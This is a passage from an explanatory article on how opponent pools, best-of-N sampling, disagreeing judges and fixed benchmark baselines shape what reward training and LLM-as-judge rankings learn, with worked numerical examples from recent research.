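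The pressure weakens again if the baseline is too strong. Against a baseline of 6, the step from 2 to 4 is again worth only 0.10, because both answers usually lose. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) identify a common situation in which better rivals do widen the gaps, where a small group of good answers is much better than a long tail of poor ones and the good answers differ moderately among themselves. Poor rivals then hardly separate the good answers, which all beat them easily. If developers shift the rivals towards the good answers, the IPO policy separates those answers more sharply but also becomes less varied.

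Actual training may not get close enough to the theoretical optimum for such differences to show. Zhang and Ranganath trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on two datasets, using three choices of h and four penalty strengths. No choice of h was consistently best, and the win rate depended more clearly on how far training had reduced the loss. They always used the original model as the baseline, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of changing opponents.

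### When a consistent order is not enough

Judges can be consistent in a weaker sense than Bradley-Terry requires. They might rank the options in a clear order, with no cycles, but find some pairs much easier to judge than others. Take three summaries of a report. C contains an obvious mistake, B is a copy of C with the mistake corrected, and A is slightly better than B but worded quite differently. Judges comparing B with C can see at once what changed, so they might prefer B 95% of the time. A is harder to compare with either, so they might prefer it to B 55% of the time and to C 65%.

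Summary A beats both B and C, but B beats C more often than A does. If C is the baseline, training will favour B, the second-best summary. If all three are in the opponent pool, training will favour A only when C makes up less than a seventh of the pool.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for any number of answers above two, there are judges whose preferences put the answers in a clear order, yet the choice of rivals can put the best answer in any position except last. They also prove that whenever one answer beats all the others, some mix of rivals puts it first. Their proof uses mixes that give more weight to the better answers, but to find a suitable mix, the developer must already know something about the preferences they are trying to learn.

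They also give a condition that prevents these reversals. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The summaries violate this condition, because A beats C only 65% of the time while B beats C 95% of the time. Bradley-Terry judges always satisfy it, and so do judges under many similar models. When it holds, IPO boosts a better answer at least as much as a worse one, whatever the opponents.

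### Rewards learned from best-of-N pairs

So far, the scores have been fixed before the baseline was chosen. But a reward model has to learn its scores from pairs, and the baseline can affect that learning too. If Bradley-Terry judges compare enough well-connected pairs, the reward model can recover the same scores whichever pairs they compared. However, developers often build pairs by best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt, a judge or an existing reward model picks the best one, and that answer is recorded as "chosen" alongside a "rejected" answer.

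Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what Bradley-Terry training learns when the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. Up to a constant for each prompt, the learned reward is

r(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)).

An answer gets a high reward if it appears more often among chosen answers than among rejected ones. The source of the rejected answers is therefore a baseline, and changing it changes the reward.

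In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar apply this to best-of-N pairs. They assume that each answer has a true score, that there are no ties and that the selector always finds the best answer. Let F(y) be the share of the model's answers that are no better than y. If the rejected answer is a fresh, independent sample from the same model, and no single answer is common, their exact result is close to

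r(y) ≈ (N − 1) · log F(y) + constant.

F rises with the true score, so the learned reward ranks all the answers to a prompt correctly for any N of at least 2. The gaps between rewards are less trustworthy because they depend on N. For the same two answers, one at the 90th percentile and one at the 60th, the gap is 0.41 when N is 2, 1.2 when N is 4 and 6.1 when N is 16. With a fixed β, a policy trained on the N = 16 reward would move much further from its reference policy than one trained on either of the others.

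The true scores affect the formula only through the ranking, so two answers of very different quality can get nearly equal rewards if the model seldom writes anything in between. Average reward can therefore still depend on which model wrote the pairs, as it does for the two programming assistants. Suppose a weak model wrote them, and 50% of its answers score −1 or less, 80% score 2 or less and 95% score 5 or less. With N = 2 and the constant left out, the average learned reward is −0.22 for the safe policy and −0.44 for the risky one. If a stronger model wrote the pairs and the shares are 10%, 20% and 80%, the averages are −1.61 for the safe policy and −1.47 for the risky one. The risky policy now has the higher average, even though the reward model ranks the individual answers correctly in both cases.

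The ranking also stays the same if the rejected answer is the worst of a separate batch of N. The reward is then close to (N − 1) log(F / (1 − F)), which widens the gaps between the top answers. When N is 2, the rewards for answers at the 98th and 99th percentiles differ by 0.70, compared with 0.01 when the rejected answer is a single fresh sample.

In practice, developers usually take both answers from the same batch, pairing the best with either a random other answer or the worst. These pairs are harder to analyse because the chosen answer is always better. Bradley-Terry training needs some inconsistency because it estimates the size of a gap from how often the worse answer wins, and here it never does. Widening any gap always lowers the training loss, so there is no finite best reward, and the result depends on the limits of the reward model. With a batch of two (N = 2), the pair is equivalent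 to an ordinary comparison by a judge who never makes a mistake.

An independently drawn rejected answer beats the chosen answer, the best of N, with probability 1/(N + 1). This happens a third of the time when N is 2 but only one time in 17 when N is 16, so data from independent pairs and same-batch pairs become more alike as N grows. For reward models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the gaps learned from same-batch pairs approach those learned from independent pairs as N grows. The average squared difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) for best-versus-random pairs, and exponentially for best-versus-worst pairs. The ranking should therefore be approximately right when N is large, but the guarantee is weak when N is small.

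Large batches widen the gaps between paired answers, which makes the order easier to learn from few pairs. But nearly all the chosen answers come from the top, so the data contain few comparisons between middling answers. On artificial data, larger batches gave more accurate reward models when pairs were scarce, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points. On real prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, and smaller batches caught up with larger ones as the number of pairs grew but did not overtake them.

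The assumption of a perfect selector is probably the weakest part of this theory. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to pick the best of N answers to school mathematics problems. As N grew, the scores of the selected answers kept rising, but the share that were correct peaked and then fell. A reward model trained on pairs from such a selector would presumably learn the selector's mistakes, and a larger N could make them worse.

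## What is learned when the judges disagree with each other?

Judges can also disagree without anyone making a mistake, as when one reader prefers a short summary and another prefers a long one. A reward model still has to give each summary a single score. Fitting it to their pooled verdicts combines their preferences like votes, and the set of summaries used for comparison can determine which summary scores highest.

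### An election with three answers

Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If the judges compare the answers in pairs, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C.

The Borda score of an answer is its average chance of beating a rival from the opponent pool:

Borda(y) = E_z[P(y beats z)],

where z is a random rival from the pool and P(y beats z) is the chance that a randomly chosen judge prefers y. An answer ties with itself, which counts as one half. If the pool holds only A and B in equal shares, A scores half of 0.5 plus half of 0.6, which is 0.55, and B scores 0.45. Adding C changes the result.

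| Opponent pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally common | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |
| All three equally common | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

C never comes first, but its presence in the pool helps B more than A, because B always beats C and A beats it only 60% of the time. If C's share of the pool is c, B's score minus A's is 0.5c − 0.1, however A and B split the rest. B therefore overtakes A once C exceeds 20% of the pool, even though no judge's preferences have changed.

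The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule in the 18th century that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. With two points for a first place and one for a second, 100 of these judges would give A 120 points, B 140 and C 40, the same order as in the pool with equal shares.

### Why reward models rank answers this way

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda scores when the reward model cannot see what makes the judges differ. A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, includes a short proof. It starts from the average training loss,

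L(r) = −E[P(y beats z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))],

where σ is the logistic curve and both answers come independently from the pool. At the minimum, a tiny change in any one reward leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E_z[P(y beats z)] = Borda(y).

The left side is the win rate that the fitted model predicts for y against the pool, and the right side is its actual win rate. Every answer is compared with the same pool, so the left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

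The fitted model matches these averages but gets individual pairs wrong. When all three answers are equally common, the best fit gives A a reward of 1.24, B a reward of 1.55 and C a reward of 0.

| Outcome | Share of judges | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A beats C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B beats C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

A's two figures add up to 1.2 in both columns, but the model reverses the order of the first pair. The effect on training can be large. Suppose that β is 0.1 and the reference policy produces A and B equally often. Training on rewards from the pool without C would make A about 58 times as common as B, while training on those from the equal pool would make B about 21 times as common as A.

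The choice of opponents does not affect ordinary reward training when the judges' verdicts follow a single Bradley-Terry formula. However, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the verdicts of a mixture of different Bradley-Terry judges generally do not follow one. The paper also points out that IPO, which maximises the average win probability, uses the Borda score as its objective. Both methods therefore depend on the pool of opponents when the judges are mixed.

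The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward for each answer that training can adjust freely. It also requires the best fit to have finite rewards, which Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee by adding a small penalty for large rewards. In a real reward model, though, changing one answer's score changes others too. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two answers in the opposite order from the one all the judges prefer.

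Developers can also change the voting rule without meaning to. Many collect several verdicts on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote. A would then win no matter how large C's share of the pool was, but the data would no longer show that 40% of judges like A least.

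### Strong and weak preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the risk to minorities with an imaginary chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. The company behind it asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. That saves the majority a small inconvenience, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

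For example, suppose 20% of the students gain 10 units of benefit from the information and 80% lose 1 unit. Students gain 1.2 units on average, but 80% of verdicts go against the information. If half the answers in the pool include the information, those answers have a Borda score of 0.35 and the rest have a score of 0.65.

The minority's loss carries little weight because each judge contributes only a rank. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when all answers are equally common, an answer's Borda score is the average percentile at which judges place it. A person can place an answer at the 99th percentile whether it changes their life or is only slightly better than the rest. The researchers don't think this is always bad, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

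The trouble can arise even when the majority is right about what is best on average. In the three-answer example, suppose the larger group values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4, so a majority prefers the answer with the higher average in every pair, but the equal pool still puts B first.

If the larger group instead values B at 9, and the smaller group values B at 10 and C at 1, every verdict stays the same but B now has the highest average, 9.4. No method can distinguish these two populations from anonymous verdicts alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from such data, however much there is.

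The learned order normally matches the order of the average scores if individual judges' scores scatter around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently between answers. This assumption seems plausible for differences in taste about phrasing. It fails for advice about the Pell Grant, which divides students far more than most admissions advice does.

Disagreement can also come from the instructions rather than the people. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which half the verdicts were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness verdicts scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time. The figure was 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness verdicts and 25% for one trained on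 both.

The last figure fell to 13% when the reward model learned a spread of possible scores for each answer and the low end of that spread was used as the score. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%.

Judges may also gain by lying. If the larger group in the three-answer example falsely said it preferred C to B, B's score in the equal pool would fall from 0.63 to 0.43 and A would win.

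### Near-duplicate answers

C's share of the pool may have nothing to do with its merits. Language models often write the same answer many times in slightly different words, so the number of versions in a dataset depends partly on how someone sampled and filtered the texts. In a pool with nine versions of A, nine of B and two of C, A leads B by 0.555 to 0.505. If a model then adds four paraphrases of C, B leads A by 0.588 to 0.563.

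*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard reward training is not robust to near-copies of an answer. Under a robust method, an added near-copy would get nearly the same reward as the original, and the other rewards would hardly change.

Their correction gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. It represents each answer as a point in space, with similar texts close together, and weights the answer by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In one illustration, three answers at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer takes away most of that answer's weight, but the two have a combined weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone.

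This method provably passes the test if judges' scores vary smoothly across the space. But somebody must still choose the space and how to measure distance in it. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" might be very close together, although judges would score them very differently.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on the request "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions and played three types of judge, who gave different weights to food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward on the original dataset, but descriptions of art overtook them when the dataset included extra near-copies. The averages barely changed with the weighted method. The researchers built this case to show the problem, and they say it does not show how common such duplicates are in real data.

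### Choosing from more than two answers

Duplicates cause a different failure when judges pick a favourite from a longer list. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model assumes that adding a third option doesn't change the ratio between the first two options' shares, a property known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) give an example with guesses at somebody's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" have equal scores. Adding the synonym "feline" with the same score reduces the predicted share for "dog" from a half to a third. In reality, "dog" would keep its half, and cat lovers would divide their votes between "cat" and "feline".

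Similar answers can split the judges' votes and reverse a learned preference. Suppose 60% of judges prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and each judge picks a favorite from two answers of the first kind and one of the second. If the 60% split evenly between their two answers, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%, so the reward model gives its highest score to the less popular kind.

Xu and colleagues reproduced this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" They took short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4, and had GPT-4 simulate judges who wanted information 70% of the time and brevity 30%. These judges chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether they saw one answer from each model or three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. If they spread their votes evenly across the three GPT-4 answers, each won only about 23% of the time, against 30%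 for the GPT-3.5 answer. A reward model trained on the pairs nearly always scored GPT-4's answers higher. One trained on the sets of four tended to favour GPT-3.5, and it predicted the judges' choices between two answers less accurately than chance.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reward training on pairs shows the flaw least. They suggest splitting a choice from a longer list into several pairs, which may help but could have other flaws. When there are only two kinds of answer and judges don't care which version of each they get, the more popular kind has the higher Borda score however many copies of each are in the pool. The mix of answers in the pool can change the winner only when there is a third kind, like C.

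Some less common methods fail even when judges compare pairs and there are only two kinds of answer. One of them, inclusive learning, treats the log-probability of each exact text as its reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that a model can phrase in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that it can phrase in 100 ways. Inclusive learning should make each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the second, so the model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Long answers have more possible phrasings, so the authors expect such methods to favour them.

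### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a method can fall short when judges disagree. In its model, each person assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers answer y to answer z with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(z))). A larger k means more decisive judges. With k = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility of the method's result.

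If each person gives one verdict, no method can guarantee a distortion below

d = (k/2) · (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k),

which is about 2.5 when k is 5. The proof uses a population much like the college applicants. Let about 9% of people value a special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.04. Every comparison then splits evenly, because a strong preference in a few people balances a weak one in many. The special answer is worth 0.092 on average and each of the others only 0.036, but nothing in the verdicts identifies it.

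Reward training without a penalty for leaving the reference policy picks the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues study its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method delivers. The lowest distortion any method can guarantee is d, and training towards a game equilibrium achieves it. They prove that reward training without the penalty has a distortion of at most d², or about 6.4 when k, which measures how decisive the judges are, is 5. For very decisive judges, its distortion is at least roughly k, which is twice the minimum.

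Keeping the policy near its reference makes the worst case for reward training much worse, because the distortion can then grow exponentially with k. A small version of the construction has three answers and k = 5. Suppose 97% of people value A, B and C at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% value them at 0, 1 and 0. About 71% of judges prefer A to B, and A's average utility is 0.194 against 0.03 for B. But B beats C 3.6% of the time and A beats C only 3.2% of the time, because the 3% strongly prefer B to C. If C makes up 99% of the pool, B gets a higher reward than A.

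This does no harm if the policy is free to write C, the best answer. But if the reference policy almost never writes C and training must stay close to it, the choice is effectively between A and B. Training then favours B, which is worth less than a sixth as much as A. The example relies on the opponent pool being very different from what the policy writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the two match. They show that it can have no upper limit for a given k if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently from the pool.

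### How often the pool changes the ranking

These bounds all describe the worst case. Shirali and colleagues looked for milder effects in surveys by the US pollster Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers divided the respondents into Republicans, Democrats and others, and used a standard choice model to estimate how strongly each group favoured each option. From these estimates they calculated how often each option would beat the others.

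When all four options were equally common in the pool, the third had the highest Borda score, though every group ranked it only second or third. The option "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Moving a fifth of the pool's weight between options was enough to change which had the highest Borda score.

The researchers then repeated the exercise on 1,519 questions from 19 surveys. Changing the pool could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the weight was enough to change the ranking.

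These results show that realistic disagreements can make rankings depend on the pool, but the setting differs from reward training. The respondents never compared options in pairs, and the options came from a survey rather than a chatbot. The other 80% of rankings stayed the same whatever the pool, which suggests that the problem does occur, but not routinely.

Shirali and colleagues also found a fairly small effect in another experiment. They relabelled a set of chatbot conversations as if some judges liked long texts, some short and some medium-length. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels ordered 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the average reward. Training only on labels that all three types of judge agreed on raised this to 93.9%. The researchers simulated the disagreement, so real disagreement could make the gap larger or smaller.

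Even when the ranking is wrong, the error can be slight. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader. One strongly favours long summaries, one strongly favours short ones, and one slightly favours medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest Borda score but a lower average reward than either of the others. The scores are nearly equal, though, at 0.502 for medium and 0.499 for long and short, so with β at 0.1, training would raise the frequency of medium summaries relative to each of the others by only about 14%. The main failure here is that training does little to promote the summaries some readers strongly favour.

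### Is the Borda winner the right one?

Some people would say that the election with three answers ended well, because every judge ranks B first or second, while 40% of them rank A last. A chatbot that must give everyone the same answer might do better with one that nobody hates. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. They also give the classic criticism that such a rule can select bland answers over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the statistics of reward training may be one reason chatbots feel like a "safe average", alongside deliberate safety training.

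This defence works best when someone has chosen the pool on purpose. If B deserves to win because everyone finds it acceptable, it should also win when C makes up 10% of the pool, but the same rule picks A in that case.

Borda scores don't always favour the compromise either. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example with three strategies, where the voters are prompts rather than people. The compromise strategy is second best on every prompt and has the highest total utility. Another strategy is best on two prompts and worst on the third, and it wins the Borda count four points to three.

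Shirali and colleagues show that two verdicts from the same person are enough to approximate the average reward better, because they give some information about how much people differ. If developers know each judge's type, they can fit a separate reward model for each type and average the results, but this requires training and storing several models. Training the policy directly on the verdicts would avoid that. But with more than three types of Bradley-Terry judge, the researchers prove that a direct method of the usual form can guarantee finding the best policy only if it discards every comparison on which the types disagree.

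## How much do results change when every model is compared with one fixed model?

The best-known automatic benchmarks for chatbots test every model against one fixed model. Each model answers the same prompts, and a judge, usually another language model, compares its answers with the fixed model's. The choice of fixed model matters least when it is about as good as the models being ranked. When it is far better or far worse, the ranking can change noticeably.

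### Why one opponent, and which one

Comparing every model with one fixed baseline is attractive because it takes fewer comparisons. Adding a 23rd model to a ranking of 22 takes 22 new sets of comparisons if every pair of models has to be compared, but only one if each model is compared only with the baseline.

AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 fairly simple instructions, takes less than three minutes and costs less than $10 per model, according to the project's description page on PyPI (*AlpacaEval*). For Arena-Hard, a more difficult alternative, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena down to 500 demanding ones (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*). Model judges often favour an answer because of its position, so Arena-Hard's judge sees each pair in both orders. This requires 1,000 judgments per model and costs about $20.

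AlpacaEval's first baseline was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. GPT-4 beat it 95.3% of the time, so a better model could score at most 4.7 points higher. In January 2024 the developers switched the baseline to GPT-4 Turbo to make the benchmark harder and bring it closer to the state of the art. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4's win rate against the new baseline was only 23.6%. GPT-4 scored lower because the baseline was stronger, though some of the fall may come from the judge, which the developers replaced at the same time.

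Arena-Hard first used GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, as its baseline. Newer models soon outperformed it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, at 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Version 2.0 of the benchmark seems to use o3-mini, a later OpenAI model, because Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* lists that model at exactly 50, the score a baseline gets against itself.

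### Twenty-two baselines on the same prompts

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters by using each of 22 models in turn as the baseline. The models answered the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, of which 500 are mostly technical problems and 250 ask for creative writing. Five open models then judged the answers of every pair of models, making 173,250 comparisons each and about 866,000 in total.

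The researchers used these verdicts to work out the ranking that each baseline would have produced. They compared each ranking with the same judge's ranking from all the pairs and with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. The table shows some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

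| Fixed baseline | Agreement with all-pairs ranking | Agreement with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 |

Using Gemma 3 27B as the baseline gives the highest agreement with the all-pairs ranking, and using Qwen3 32B gives the highest agreement with human votes. Using o3 gives the lowest agreement with both. Of the 231 pairs of models, 5 come out in the opposite order to the all-pairs ranking when Gemma is the baseline, compared with 21 when o3 is. About 21% of pairs come out in the opposite order to human votes with Qwen3 32B as the baseline, compared with about 34% with o3.

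OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, was the worst baseline for all five judges by both standards. The evidence against weak baselines is less consistent. When the standard was the all-pairs ranking, Llama 4 Maverick, which did poorly in DeepSeek-V3's ranking, was a below-average baseline for three judges but an above-average one for the other two.

The 0.581 for Qwen3 32B is probably partly due to luck. It is higher than the agreement between the all-pairs ranking and the human ranking, which is about 0.5, and the best baseline by this measure varied from judge to judge. A developer who used Qwen3 32B as the baseline for a new set of models should expect a smaller advantage.

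Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge. Depending on the judge, the best and worst baselines differ by 0.16 to 0.30 in their agreement with human votes, while the judges' averages range from 0.34 to 0.51. Comparing ranges tends to slightly overstate the baseline's effect, because there are 22 baselines and only five judges, and the extremes of a larger group are usually further apart. But the standard deviations are also similar, at 0.04 to 0.07 between baselines for a given judge and about 0.06 between the judges' averages.

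Agreement with the all-pairs ranking varied more on AlpacaEval's instructions, with 11 mostly older models. It was highest, at 0.964, with Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen2 72B as the baseline, and lowest, at 0.600, with Falcon 40B, a much weaker model. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, apparently AlpacaEval's own baseline, gave the second-lowest agreement, 0.782.

### What saturation wastes

The best explanation for o3's poor performance as a baseline is saturation, where comparisons fall on the flat end of the Bradley-Terry curve. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so counting wins cannot show which of the others answered better.

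A little algebra shows why a baseline in the middle does better. Suppose that a share p of the models beat the baseline on some prompt, and ignore ties. If someone picks two of the models at random, the chance that one beat the baseline and the other lost to it is about

2p(1 − p).

A fixed baseline separates two models on a given prompt only when one beats it and the other loses to it. This happens for at most half of the pairs, when half the models beat the baseline, and for only 18% of pairs when 10% or 90% of the models do. A direct comparison, by contrast, always gives some information about the two models involved.

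The judges in the study could also rate a win or loss as slight or clear, which separates more pairs of models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the models' verdicts against the baseline differ in any way. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share among the 22 baselines. If Arena-Hard 2.0 does use o3-mini, it was a good choice for this set of models. Across the baselines, the informative share accounted for about 59% of the variation in agreement with the all-pairs ranking.

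A low share means a benchmark needs more prompts. The next table shows how many are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better than another, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Informative prompts won by the better model | Informative prompts needed | Total needed at 61% informative | Total needed at 45% informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
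| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard 2.0 has 750 prompts, which is enough to reliably detect a 60–40 split with either baseline but too few to reliably detect a 55–45 split, even with the better one. For a small advantage and an average baseline, a test that also uses the size of each win reduces the number of prompts needed from 1,143 to 930, which is still more than Arena-Hard 2.0 has.

Li and colleagues found that the original 500 prompts separated 87.4% of pairs of models, meaning that the 95% confidence intervals of their scores did not overlap. This is consistent with the figures above because the 20 models tested ranged from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama 2 70B, so most pairs were far apart. A benchmark can separate those pairs easily and still fail to detect a slight improvement between last month's version of a model and this month's.

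Adding prompts does not make up for a badly chosen baseline. With around 600 prompts, rankings from the average baseline agreed with human votes about as well as the all-pairs ranking did, but rankings from o3 still agreed much less. A small trial run with just 10 prompts and at least three of the models was more useful. It estimated each baseline's informative share well enough to identify the worst choices, and the estimates had a correlation of more than 0.86 with the shares on the full dataset.

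### Near-ties, cycles and answer order

Ranking models against a fixed baseline also assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive. If A beats the baseline and the baseline beats B, the ranking puts A above B without comparing them directly. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using AlpacaEval's instructions with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged its preferences.

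For several sets of three models, they counted the instructions on which the three pairwise verdicts were inconsistent. Their main count treats any win probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and it includes patterns such as two ties and a win. A second count has no tie range, so it comes closer to counting only true cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
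|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Only the lower two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Only the upper two close | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The count with ties overstates the problem. If A beats B 52% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 54% chance against C. These results count as two ties and a win, even though the judge is consistent. Without ties, GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were inconsistent on 23 of the 805 instructions when the three models were close, and on 2 when they were far apart.

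Many of these contradictions depend more on the order of the answers than on their content. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, swapping the answers reversed at least one verdict on more than 96% of instructions. Averaging the two orders then gave a preference near 50%, so the weaker judge produced many near-ties. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three close models, there were 217 instructions on which none of its verdicts changed when the answers were swapped, and only one of those was intransitive even by the broader count. Asking the judge to reason before answering made its verdicts less sensitive to order, but raised the broader count from 68 instructions to 153. A checklist of criteria lowered that count slightly, to 64.

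When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions, they found no cycles among their 20 models. When they showed the judge each pair only once, in a random order, they found one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. So balancing the order is an easy and fairly effective precaution against cycles, at least for a strong judge.

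Rankings still shifted with the baseline. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout, and any two baselines gave 61% of models the same rank on average. Exact rank is a strict measure, since swapping two neighbouring models changes both their ranks, but the result shows that the choice of baseline can matter even when there are no cycles.

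Xu and colleagues attribute the shifts to intransitivity, but a perfectly consistent judge could produce them too. As with the three summaries of a report, A can beat B but beat C less often than B does, so a ranking with C as the baseline puts B above A. With whole models, this can happen even if the judge ranks the answers to every prompt in a clear order, because A and B may be good at different things. For example, if C is bad at writing code, its answers are a poor test of which model writes the best code. Strict contradictions were rare, so such differences may well explain more of the shifts than faulty judging does.

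### An opponent that developers know in advance

A fixed baseline also gives developers a known set of answers to beat, and the easiest way to beat them was to write longer ones. Dubois and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own standard answers on AlpacaEval. It won 64.3% of the time when prompted to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when prompted to be concise.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if each answer were as long as the baseline's. They fit a formula to the judge's verdicts:

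P(win) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term),

where σ is the logistic curve. The model term reflects how good the model is overall compared with the baseline. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers, with diminishing returns as it grows, and the instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions suit the baseline better than others. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

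With this correction, the verbose version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 51.6% and the concise version scored 41.9%. GPT-4, whose answers were about two-thirds as long as the baseline's, rose from 23.6% to 38.1%, while several open models with long answers fell. Across 38 models, agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings, measured by Spearman correlation, increased from 0.94 to 0.98.

Arena-Hard's developers made a similar correction that also covers headings, bold type and lists. Li and colleagues found that asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without the correction, but slightly lowered it when the correction was applied.

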